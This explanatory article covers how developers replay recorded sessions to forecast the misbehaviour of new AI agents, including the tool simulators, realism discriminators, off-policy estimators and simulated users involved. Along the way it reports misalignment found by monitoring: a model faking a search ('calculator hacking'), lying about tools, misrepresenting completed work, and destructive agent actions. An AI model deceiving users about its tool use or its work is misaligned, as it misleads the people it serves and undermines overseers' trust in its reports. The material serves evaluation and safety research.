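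The bound also applies to GPT-6 Astra. The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, its highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 5.5 per 100,000, even if the monitor never misses a case.

All these figures assume independent sessions. Forty turns from one conversation carry less information than forty turns from different people, and rerunning one prefix 100 times doesn't produce 100 independent sessions.

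A failure that appears only once may go unrecognised, particularly if nobody was looking for that kind. Williams and colleagues accounted for this in their post-release audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new types of misalignment. Before the audit, they worked out how common a new type would have to be for them to be confident of finding it.

They required each new type to occur at least 10 times in the sample. They also assumed at most 10 new types and allowed a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each. Because the count varies by chance, the expected number of occurrences has to be about 20 for the chance of seeing fewer than 10 to be only 0.5%. Twenty in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, which is their detection threshold. The same calculation works for replayed sessions.

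The threshold assumes perfect recall, meaning the audit finds and confirms every new type of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times. If the audit noticed only half of the occurrences and still needed to notice 10, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity comes from a single behaviour, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The audit detected this in replays, but only in a retrospective test, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited. Even with perfect recall, a service that sends 10 million responses a day could produce more than 280 cases a day of a misbehaviour just below the threshold.

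### Failures too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and the developer would need 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI gives one in 200,000 as the limit for its replays. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

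The developer's options depend on why the failure is rare. It may require an unusual input. For example, the coding agent might delete the wrong folder only when a file name contains a particular symbol. Rerunning the date-parser session will never reveal that fault, so the developer needs more recorded sessions or a test written to trigger it. Other failures arise by chance in the agent's output. An agent given an ordinary request might choose a destructive command once in a million runs. For failures of this kind, it makes sense to study one prefix intensively.

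Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study failures of this second kind in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, using importance sampling, which is oversampling applied to the model's outputs. They alter the model's weights so that it fails more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular destructive output, each such output counts as one-thousandth of a failure.

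This gives the right answer on average, but a single run can be badly wrong. The altered model may fail mostly in one easy way and very rarely in another way that the original would fail. Those rare failures carry very large weights, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their most easily checked setting, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate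 on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That error is large, but the estimates could still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

The larger of the two models tested has only about 2.6 billion parameters. Long agent trajectories are a further difficulty, because the correction for a whole output is the product of one ratio per token, and small mismatches compound as the output grows. A coding session with dozens of tool calls is much harder than the cases in these experiments.

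Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test set to forecast what will happen with a much larger one. Each query has some probability of eliciting a behaviour, even if the first few attempts fail, and they extrapolate from those probabilities. For example, 100 failed jailbreaks can help predict whether any of 100,000 similar ones will succeed. The forecast requires both sets to come from the same distribution, which is a strong condition when a new agent can do things the old one couldn't. Williams and colleagues point out that old sessions may never trigger a failure that depends on a new capability, and better sampling of those sessions won't help.

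### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside researchers usually have no private sessions to sample. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who explicitly agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

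Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, in either direction, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better on a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but not reliable enough to settle a close decision between two versions.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some misbehaviour is hard to recognise without it. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found a similarly small average loss of accuracy. However,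 the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a confident reply looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with its private data. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. This is surprising because Petri tests for dangerous behaviour such as deception, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Ordinary conduct may predict conduct when more is at stake, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults such as made-up facts could drive both scores. They note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

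A more basic problem with using WildChat to test agents is that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories closely tied to agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, and found errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. An outsider who wanted to replay something like the date-parser session would need a public collection of recent sessions that include tool use, checked against a developer's private records as WildChat was.

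## How can an agent be replayed without touching live systems?

An agent's next move depends on the results its tools return, and a replay has no ideal source for those results. Recorded results cover only the calls the current agent made, and the candidate may make different ones. Live tools can respond to any call, but their data has changed since the recording, and the candidate could do real damage with them. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased agent with live access could leak sensitive information during a test meant to forecast such leaks. Recreating the original environment exactly can also be impractical, because a single session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation.

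Suppose the developer cuts the date-parser session after step 1 and has the candidate continue from there on the live systems. The fix is already merged, so the candidate would find nothing to repair. If it submitted a change anyway, the programmer would receive a review request for a problem he solved weeks ago. The developer needs another source of tool results, and may need a different one for each tool.

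### Recorded results in their original order

The simplest method returns the recorded results in order. The candidate's first tool call, whatever it is, receives the result of the search in step 2, and its second receives the contents of the parser's file from step 3. No tool runs, so the candidate can't harm anything. If it makes the same calls as the current agent, the developer learns whether it draws the right conclusions from the same evidence.

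Mock replay suits diagnosis better than repair. Vispute and Kadam illustrate it with an agent that investigates a database failure by checking network addresses, the state of each server and the system logs. Checking one of these doesn't change the others, so a new model can reason from the recorded results. In the date-parser session, though, the candidate's edit should change the next test result.

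Playing back recorded responses in a fixed order can wrongly fail even an agent that only reads. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, rejects this method because agents may reorder their calls for no important reason. In Song's example, an agent used to fetch a customer's submission before a policy, but a change to its prompt reverses the order. Either order is fine, but fixed playback returns the submission when the agent asks for the policy, and the test fails. Similarly, if the date-parser candidate ran the tests before searching the code, it would receive search results instead of a test report.

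A replay tool can at least stop when the agent's calls don't match the recording. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, ends a replay by default if the agent makes a call with no recorded response or leaves a recorded response unused. A permissive setting lets the replay continue with a warning and logs every mismatch. Stopping keeps the candidate from working with the wrong file. But a new model will rarely repeat an old one's calls exactly, so the default setting would probably end most of its replays within a few steps.

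### Running only the changed part

Recorded results are more useful when the developer has changed the harness but not the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for testing such changes against past incidents. The tool divides a run at its boundaries, the points where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. At each boundary, it stores the input, the output and details such as the model version.

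In a full replay, every boundary returns its stored output, so the model never runs and the replay tests only the ordinary code between the boundaries. In what Chawla and Koul call cut-point replay, the developer picks some boundary crossings to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest. The live crossings can be anywhere in the run, whereas in a shadow replay everything after the cut point is new.

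Suppose the firm behind the coding agent changes its submission tool to reject any change unless the tests have run since the last edit. The developer could serve steps 1 to 10 from the record, run step 11 live against a copy of the review system, and check that the tool accepts the submission. The developer could also use a session in which the agent skipped the tests to check that the tool rejects the submission.

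Chawla and Koul's benchmark has six incidents, including a refund whose amount was taken from the order number, an email sent to too wide an audience and a deleted production file. In each one, the agent calls the model, then a tool, then the model again. In the trading incident, a request to sell about $1,000 of stock leads the agent to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test uses the recorded response for the first model call, then runs the tool and the second model call live. The test fails with the original tool, as it should, and passes with a tool that caps the value of a trade.

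The researchers compared the cut-point test with a baseline that returns the recorded result at every boundary. In all six incidents, the cut-point test rejected the faulty tool and accepted both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. The baseline rejected all three versions every time because it returned the recorded unsafe result without running any of them.

They then made 192 variants of the repaired tools, each with one small change to a comparison, a logical operator or a constant. The cut-point tests caught 51 and the baseline caught none. Catching 51 is a better result than it seems, because no test built from these recordings could have caught 110 of the other 141. In those 110, the change was either in code that the recorded input never reached or didn't affect the tool's decision about that input. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label and still blocked the unsafe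 action. The 110 do show a weakness of tests built from single incidents, because each recording tests a tool on only one input.

Chronicle takes little time to run. Recording takes about 23 microseconds per crossing, and one pass of the cut-point tests takes 3.6 milliseconds. Full replays gave identical results in 20 repetitions. But all six agents used a scripted stand-in for the model, so the results confirm that the playback works but don't show how well it works with a real model whose output varies. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, and they don't claim that the success rate would hold for other incidents.

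In a shadow replay of a new model, the model runs live and the tool results come from the record. This exposes a weakness in how Chronicle finds stored results. It looks up each result by the boundary's name and the number of times the agent has crossed it, so the second request to open a file receives whatever the second such request returned in the recording. The current agent opened the parser's file in step 3 and the failing test in step 5. A candidate that opened them in the opposite order would get the wrong file's contents both times. Chronicle raises an error if the number of calls changes, but both agents make two. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses this kind of reordering and say that a fix would be easy to add.

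### Results matched to the call

Song's alternative uses test doubles, software that stands in for real tools during a test. Each double looks for a recorded result that fits the current point in the simulated session and has the same parameters as the candidate's call, ignoring trivial differences in form. Calls no longer have to follow the recorded order, so the candidate can open the failing test first and still receive the right file.

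The double has to track the state of the session because the same call can have different correct results. The current agent ran the same tests in steps 4 and 10, and they failed before the parser edit and passed after it. Comparing parameters alone isn't enough to select the right result. A double that also tracks edits can return the failure until the candidate changes the parser, but after that it can only return the result recorded after the current agent's edit. If the candidate's edit is wrong, the recorded pass will hide the regression.

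Matching therefore gives the candidate some freedom to choose its own route, but only through material that the current agent happened to collect. If the candidate searches for a different word or opens a file that the current agent ignored, no recorded result fits, and the double's response can mislead it badly. In discussing how agents should treat evidence, Song insists on the difference between a search that found nothing and a search that failed, which also matters here. If a double returns an empty list for an unrecorded search, the candidate may conclude that the code has no setting for the order of day and month, and write a second one. The developer would then blame the candidate for a fault in the replay.

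Song also wants experts to review the recorded results before use and to keep the missing values, conflicts and errors in them, because tidied data would make the replay easier than the real task. The replay resets the agent's memory between cases so that one session can't influence the next. For tasks that change things over several turns, Song extends the doubles into a simulator, but warns that recorded results stop being valid once the candidate takes an unrecorded path. Song supports this approach with argument and worked examples and reports no controlled experiment.

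### Running the tools again in a container

For coding work, the developer can often run the tools for real on a copy of the code. The developer sets up a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software, and loads the repository at the commit, or saved version, that was current during the session. The candidate's commands run there. The parser in this copy still misreads 03/04/2026, and when the candidate edits the code, the next test run tests the edited code. This shows whether a new fix works more directly than a recorded or simulated result can.

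Restoring the commit alone may not be enough. Williams and colleagues also restore untracked files, which sit in the programmer's folder but aren't part of the repository's history. If the date parser read its settings from such a file, every candidate would fail without it. The copy should also leave out anything later than the cut point. Otherwise, a candidate that looked through recent changes, as the current agent did in step 6, could find the merged fix and copy it.

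A container can't reproduce everything outside the repository. Installing a package may require a network connection, a test may depend on today's date, and an invoice importer may fetch files from a customer's storage. If the developer allows network access, a password in one of the untracked files could let the candidate into a live system. Chawla and Koul advise running destructive tools only in a sandbox, an environment whose changes can't spread, and a container with network access and working passwords doesn't meet that standard.

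Preparing working containers for thousands of repositories also takes a lot of effort. *SWE-World* (2026) proposes a partial substitute in which a simple sandbox runs the commands that read, search or edit files, while a trained model predicts what the agent would see if it ran the code. When the agent submits its final change, another trained model writes a test report and decides whether the work passed. That could save useful effort in training, where an agent needs many practice runs. It is less suitable for a release decision about the date parser, because the developer wants to know whether the candidate's edit makes the failing test pass, and this system would only predict the result.

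### Read-only access to services

Some tools depend on services that no container can hold, such as an issue tracker or a web search. The developer can let the replay read from these services but not change them. If the candidate looks up the report of the failing import, it gets a real report in the real format, but in today's version, which may be marked as solved and link to the merged fix. Read-only access works better for material that changes slowly, such as a programming library's documentation.

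Reading can do harm too. For example, a candidate that searches the web for an error message may send a customer's name to an outside company.

Blocking writes may also make the candidate look worse than it is. In real use, the submission in step 11 succeeds and the agent stops. In the replay, a permission error might prompt the candidate to look for another way to submit its change, and a grader could count that as misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment, and a blocked write adds a failure that didn't occur in real use. To avoid this, the developer needs a tool that appears to accept the submission without sending it anywhere.

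### Results written by a language model

A tool simulator can replace the live systems. It is a language model that receives the candidate's call and writes what the tool might have returned, which for step 11 would be a confirmation with a plausible review number. Because the simulator can respond to any call, the candidate can take any route, including a harmful one. If it tries to delete a customer's files, the simulator can report success, so the developer sees the attempt and no files are lost.

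A simulator may return a response that is plausible but wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated tools for personal applications with the real ones. Both start from the same data, so a missing user account can't be mistaken for a fault in the simulation. A simulator that had only the tools' documentation produced generic error messages where the real servers returned specific codes and formats. Simulated tools built with data on the real tools' behaviour scored roughly three times as high on two measures of textual similarity. These details affect what an agent does next. A coding agent will probably respond differently to "permission denied" than to "no such file", but a generic "request failed" doesn't identify which problem occurred.

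Long sessions are harder to simulate because every result has to fit all the earlier ones. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can reliably replace real execution, cites earlier work in which a model's predictions became less accurate as interdependent changes accumulated. Suppose the candidate renames a function, edits three files that use it and runs the tests. If the simulator misses one of those edits, it may report a failure that the real code wouldn't produce, and the candidate may then try to fix code that already works.

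### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues combined these methods in an experiment on OpenAI's own coding agent. They took their sample of about 120,000 employee Codex trajectories, which GPT-5.4 had produced, and had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. The aim was to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. GPT-5.4 acted as the tool simulator, with four kinds of help:

- The original trajectory, so that an identical call could receive the recorded result and a similar call an adapted version. The simulator could also reproduce temporary failures from the original run, such as a lost connection.
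- The code as it stood at the time, in a container. The simulator could run the candidate's command there and return the real output, provided the command needed no network or outside data.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which showed what a tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services, which helped the simulator work out what a request would probably have returned.

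In the date-parser session, such a simulator could take the search result from the record, run the tests in the container, and base the confirmation in step 11 on confirmations from other sessions. It would have to invent a result only when none of these sources could provide one.

The researchers measured realism with a discriminator, a model that tries to tell real data from simulated data, also based on GPT-5.4. It was given the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn in random order, one from the real session and one from the replay, and had to pick the real one. The replay passed for the real version only 11.6% of the time without the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of help they tested appeared to improve the result on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

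The researchers also used agents to tune the prompts over eight rounds, alternating between making the simulator better at fooling the discriminator and making the discriminator harder to fool.

OpenAI has made replays of this kind part of its release process. Its GPT-5.5 system card includes an evaluation of coding agents on replayed internal traffic, and its GPT-5.6 card forecasts misaligned behaviour from replays of both ChatGPT and internal traffic.

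### What the even split proves

The rise from 11.6% to 49.5% is good evidence that the extra material made the replays more realistic, because the discriminator picked the real run 88.4% of the time when the simulator lacked that material. But the 49.5% figure shows only that this discriminator could no longer pick out the real run more often than chance.

GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the discriminator, which probably made parity easier to reach. If it has learned the wrong wording for a service's errors, it will reproduce that wording as simulator and fail to flag it as discriminator. Song warns that simulators and graders can share such blind spots, and recommends confirming any simulated improvement with a canary release.

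The comparison is further complicated because the real run came from GPT-5.4 and the replay from GPT-5.5, so the discriminator compared two different agents as well as real and simulated tool results. It may have picked some real runs because GPT-5.4's style was familiar, which would have made parity harder to reach. It may also have picked some replays because GPT-5.5's work was more polished. These errors could offset each other and produce an average near 50% even if many simulations were easy to detect. Suppose the discriminator spots a badly invented tool result in half of the pairs, and in the other half wrongly chooses the replay because its code looks better. The replay would then win exactly 50% of the time, although half of the simulations were easy to detect. Using GPT-5.4 to replay its own sessions would remove the difference between agents.

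Eight rounds of tuning may also have overfitted the simulator to one discriminator. The researchers strengthened the discriminator as they went, so the simulator couldn't simply exploit a fixed weakness, but the two prompts were still developed against each other. A stricter test would use new sessions and a discriminator built on another company's model that had played no part in the tuning. It would be better still to have engineers who know the tools judge at least a small sample.

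Even a perfect score with such judges would show only that the simulated results are realistic, not that they are accurate. A report that all tests pass looks equally real whether or not the candidate's edit works. Realism keeps the candidate from noticing the test, but the developer also needs to know whether the work succeeded. In OpenAI's system, the container supplies accurate results for many commands, but the discriminator's score doesn't measure how often the simulator had to guess the rest. The score also may not apply to sessions whose code is harder to reconstruct, which the sample left out.

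Replaying the same agent gives more relevant evidence, because it compares the agent's behaviour with the record. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex traffic with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". That is encouraging, even allowing for the current agent's advantage with recorded results.

GPT-5.5 behaved worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories in the same kind of replay, most likely because it was more prone to misbehave in this work. But it would also have made more calls that weren't in the record, and so received more invented results. If some of those looked like tool failures, they could have caused part of the misbehaviour. A developer could test for this by logging the source of every result and comparing the two agents only on sessions where nearly all results came from the record or the container.

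## What does a replay measure after the new agent departs from the record?

Divergence occurs when the candidate does something that isn't in the record. After that, the user's recorded replies no longer apply. A container or a tool simulator can produce results for tool calls that the current agent never made, but the user is harder to replace.

Suppose the developer cuts the date-parser session after step 1 and uses the programmer's second message as the reply when the candidate asks him a question. In the original session, the current agent asked whether all imported dates put the day first, and he replied, "Yes, all of them." The candidate asks whether any customers put the month first, and the replay gives the same reply. The candidate concludes that 03/04/2026 means 4 March, leaves the parser alone and rewrites the failing test. A grader would record a serious regression, although the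 candidate asked a sensible question and acted reasonably on a false answer.

Other divergences matter less. If the candidate fixes the parser without asking, the programmer's message arrives after the job is done and probably changes nothing. If it reads the failing test before the parser's file, it reaches the same result by different steps. A divergence is serious when the user would have said something else.

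### How quickly the record runs out

If the candidate has a 95% chance of matching the record at each step, the share of sessions still on the record after *n* steps is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, or about 36% after 20 steps and 8% after 50. More than half of the sessions have diverged by step 14. Raising the chance to 99% keeps 61% of 50-step sessions on the record, but only about 5% of sessions with 300 tool calls.

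The steps in a real session aren't independent. The matching rate also depends on what the developer counts as a match, because hardly any candidate will repeat the current agent's messages word for word, but many will open the same file.

The sessions that stay on the record are also unusual, because they tend to be ones where there is a single obvious way to proceed or where the candidate happens to work like the current agent. A developer who grades only those sessions tests the candidate where it had the least opportunity to do better or worse than the current agent.

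### Keeping only the events that match

Researchers who build recommendation systems face a simpler version of this problem, which they call off-policy evaluation. They use records of one policy, or rule for choosing actions, to estimate how well another would do. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, studied this on Yahoo's front page, where a program chose one news article to feature for each visitor. The log contained the visitor's details, the featured article and whether the visitor clicked on it. Nobody could know whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article.

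Their replay estimator goes through the log one visit at a time and works out which article the new policy would have featured. If the visitor saw that article, the visit counts; otherwise the estimator discards it. Write *x<sub>t</sub>* for the visitor, *a<sub>t</sub>* for the article shown, and *r<sub>t</sub>* for the result, which is 1 for a click and 0 for none. The estimated click rate of a new policy π is

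Σ *r<sub>t</sub>* · **1**[π(*x<sub>t</sub>*) = *a<sub>t</sub>*] / Σ **1**[π(*x<sub>t</sub>*) = *a<sub>t</sub>*]

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the two choices match and 0 if they don't.

The method works because Yahoo had picked the articles at random for one group of visitors. With *K* articles, every visit has a 1/*K* chance of matching, whoever the visitor is, so the matching visits are a fair sample of all visits. If the log is long enough to supply a fixed number of matches, the estimate is provably unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

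If the old policy did not choose at random, the same calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the visitors are football fans, who click on a football story 10% of the time, and the rest click on it 1% of the time. A new policy that shows the story to everyone would get a click rate of 5.5%. But if the old policy showed it only to fans, all the matching visits come from fans, and the estimate is 10%. A developer who keeps only the agent sessions that match the record makes the same kind of mistake.

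The Yahoo team's estimates were very close to real click rates over ten days in November 2009, both for individual articles and for the whole policy each day. About 20 articles were available at any moment, so the estimator kept roughly one visit in 20. That left enough data because the log held about 40 million events.

Even here, the researchers had to allow for what users had seen earlier. Visitors served by the live policy kept seeing the same winning article, which probably made them less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group saw a mixture. The researchers therefore counted repeated views of one article as a single visit. A programmer's reply to a coding agent depends far more on what came before it than a click on an article does.

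### Importance weights

The old policy doesn't have to choose uniformly, as long as its choices were random and their probabilities are known. The evaluator can then correct for them with importance sampling, which weights each result by the new policy's probability of making that choice divided by the old policy's.

Suppose the old policy showed the football story to 90% of fans and 10% of non-fans. The new policy shows it to everyone, so each fan who saw the story counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 visits, and each non-fan who saw it counts as 1/0.1, or 10 visits. The weighted click rate is again 5.5%.

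A session is a sequence of choices, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) gives the standard formula:

*w* = ∏<sub>*t*=1…*H*</sub> π<sub>e</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*) / π<sub>b</sub>(*a<sub>t</sub>* | *s<sub>t</sub>*)

Here *H* is the number of steps, *s<sub>t</sub>* is the situation at step *t*, and *a<sub>t</sub>* is the recorded action. π<sub>e</sub> is the policy under evaluation, and π<sub>b</sub> is the policy that produced the log. The developer multiplies each session's result by the session's weight and averages over all sessions.

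The average is still right in theory, but multiplying the probability ratios from every step makes it extremely unstable. Suppose the current agent tosses a coin between two actions at every step, and the candidate always takes the first. About one in a million 20-step sessions (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576) will match the candidate at every step, and that session counts as about a million sessions. A developer with 100,000 sessions will probably have no match and estimate a success rate of zero. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of sessions needed for a given accuracy can grow as 2<sup>*H*</sup>, where *H* is the number of steps.

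Smaller differences between the agents cause the same problem. If the candidate takes the first action 80% of the time, 100,000 sessions of 20 steps give about as much information as 210 ordinary ones. At 50 steps, they give less information than one ordinary session. These figures come from the usual rule of dividing the sample size by the average squared weight.

Statisticians have found ways to reduce this instability, but none suits a coding agent very well. One method weights each reward only by the choices made before it. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this doesn't always reduce the variance for sessions of finite length. The method doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as with the merged fix in step 12, because every choice comes before that reward.

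*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, regardless of the route. This should help most when situations recur, as they do in a board game or a warehouse. A coding agent's situation includes the whole conversation and the current state of the code, so two sessions rarely reach the same one.

### Why agent records rarely meet the conditions

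Yahoo showed random articles to some of its visitors, but a developer can't reasonably have an agent take random actions in customers' code. The current agent's wording varies from run to run, but its important decisions may hardly vary. If it asks about date order in 999 of every 1,000 sessions like the programmer's, then only one session in 1,000 is relevant to a candidate that always edits the parser immediately, and that session gets a weight of 1,000. If the current agent always asks, there is no session to weight.

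The probabilities are usually missing too, because session records mostly store what the agent wrote and did. The developer can try to recompute them by running the stored text through the old model, if it still has the exact version and settings, but an outside evaluator has to estimate them. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models offline, warns that such estimates are expensive and may misrepresent the model that produced the log. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logging policy as unknown, since the records may come from a mixture of configurations.

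The number of possible actions is the hardest obstacle. Yahoo's program chose among about 20 articles, while an agent can write any message. Even if the current agent gave each token of a 100-token message a 90% probability, the whole message would have a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Two wordings of the same question also count as different actions. A developer could group actions by meaning, such as "asks about date order", but would then have to estimate the probability of each group.

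Newer methods avoid the ratios. OTROPE uses optimal transport to match the candidate's ungraded responses to graded responses from the old model. This assumes that similar responses deserve similar grades, but changing one character in a date format can make a correct fix wrong. The world-model paper trains a model to simulate what would happen under the candidate, which avoids unstable weights but introduces the simulation's errors. None of these methods gives an agent developer the guarantee that Yahoo had, so the developer has to choose among approximations.

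| Method | Earlier turns the candidate sees | Source of the next user message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only the next turn | Recorded | None needed | Misses everything that follows |
| Restart from the record at every turn | Recorded | Recorded | The candidate inherits the current agent's work |
| Keep the candidate's own replies | Its own | Recorded | The user's messages may no longer fit |
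| Continue with a simulated user | Its own | A language model | The simulated user may not act like the real one |

### Starting from someone else's conversation

The simplest choice is to grade only the next turn, as Williams and colleagues did. Every message before the cut point really occurred, and the replay stops before the user would have to reply. A coding agent can do a lot of work in one turn. If the developer cuts the date-parser session after step 8, the candidate's turn includes the edit, the tests and the submission.

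Restarting at every turn repeats this throughout the session. The candidate responds to the request in step 1, and the developer grades that response and discards it. The candidate then responds to the programmer's answer in step 8, with the recorded steps 1 to 8 as context. This method tests late turns as well as early ones and never pairs a reply with the wrong question. However, it tests each turn separately, so the results can't show whether the candidate could have completed the session by itself.

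The recorded history also affects the grades. Zhu, Du and colleagues measured this with role-playing chatbots in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026). They took five real conversations of more than 20 turns and wrote a better and a worse version of the chatbot's side, keeping the user's messages and the events of the story fixed. They then had four other chatbots continue from each version. The better history raised the average grade by about 0.21 on a five-point scale compared with the original, and the worse one lowered it by about 0.13.

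Those effects are modest and come from five conversations in a field very different from programming. The effect could be larger where the history contains facts, such as the programmer's answer about date order in step 8, as well as style. Giving two candidates the same history makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show which of them would have asked about date order.

In *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021), Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether the choice of conversation history can change which system looks best among programs that answer a series of questions about a passage of text. In the standard test, a system answers recorded questions and, before each new one, is given the correct answers to the earlier ones. The researchers instead had people question four systems directly, and collected 1,446 conversations with about 15,000 questions and answers.

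On the standard test, GraphFlow scored 64.9 for accuracy and BERT, a simpler system, scored 63.2. With live questioners, BERT did better, answering correctly 82.6% of the time compared with 81.0% for GraphFlow. The best system on the standard test, ExCorD, led the next best, HAM, by 2.3 points, but with live questioners they were nearly level, at 87.9% and 87.8%.

The people also asked different questions depending on the system. About 35% of their questions to BERT had no answer in the passage, compared with 21% for GraphFlow. GraphFlow offered an answer more often, right or wrong, which gave people more to follow up on. A fixed set of recorded questions can't reproduce that effect.

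### Recorded messages after new replies

The developer can also leave the candidate's own replies in the conversation and continue with the recorded user messages. This method produced the misleading "Yes, all of them." Li, Gao and colleagues examined 100 conversations in which ExCorD's own answers replaced the correct ones, and found that 23% of the recorded questions either no longer made sense or now had a different correct answer.

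The largest group, 44% of the invalid questions, referred to something missing from the new conversation. For example, the recorded answerer named a band's first song, and the next question was "How did it fare?" ExCorD had reported that it couldn't find an answer, so "it" referred to nothing. In about 40% of this group, the cause was a wrong answer from the system. In another 37%, the system's answer was correct but differed from the recorded one, and the replay still made the conversation harder.

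Despite its flaws, this method ranked the four systems in an order consistent with the human results, which the standard test had failed to do. This may be partly because each system had to continue from its own mistakes. But ranking four systems is a weak test. When the researchers compared pairs of systems passage by passage, every automatic method agreed with people less than 70% of the time.

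They also tried repairing the questions with a program that looked for words such as "it" or "she" whose meaning had changed and replaced them with the original name. It found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of those it flagged were invalid. The repair improved agreement with people for most pairs of systems. In the date-parser replay, the same approach would turn "Yes, all of them" into "Yes, all imported dates put the day first". The candidate could use that answer whatever it had asked, but rewriting can't supply an answer the programmer never gave.

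Mismatched messages matter less when the researcher wants to isolate the agent's side of a conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes a model's earlier replies and replays the same user messages to find out how those replies affect the final result. The paper states that its findings apply only to those user messages and don't account for how the user might later adapt. A developer who replays recorded messages should report the same limit.

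### Simulated users

The developer can have a language model play the user to get a reply that fits what the new agent said. The model could receive the recorded session as background, which would include the facts that the day comes first in the programmer's dates and that he wanted a small fix.

It is hard to make the model reveal this only when a real user would. If it mentions the date order in its first message, a candidate that never asks questions will do just as well as one that does. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a freely acting simulator could drift away from its scenario or disclose facts at the wrong time, while a fixed script couldn't adapt to the agent. In their own simulator, one model call reads the agent's last message, fixed rules determine whether the user should answer, object or move on, and another model call writes the user's message. The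 rules make the simulated user's decisions easy to inspect, but a real person might have decided differently.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and succeeded 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one.

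The researchers describe the simulators as an "easy mode". The simulators were too polite, gave too much information at once and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. For example, 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation instead produced lower success rates than people did, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following. In a small trial, prompting a simulator to act more like the people brought some of its habits closer to theirs but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

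*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone can change the result. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when a newer version of Claude Sonnet replaced an older one as the simulated customer. A developer therefore has to test the current agent and the candidate with the same simulator, or they may mistake the effect of a different simulator for an improvement in the agent.

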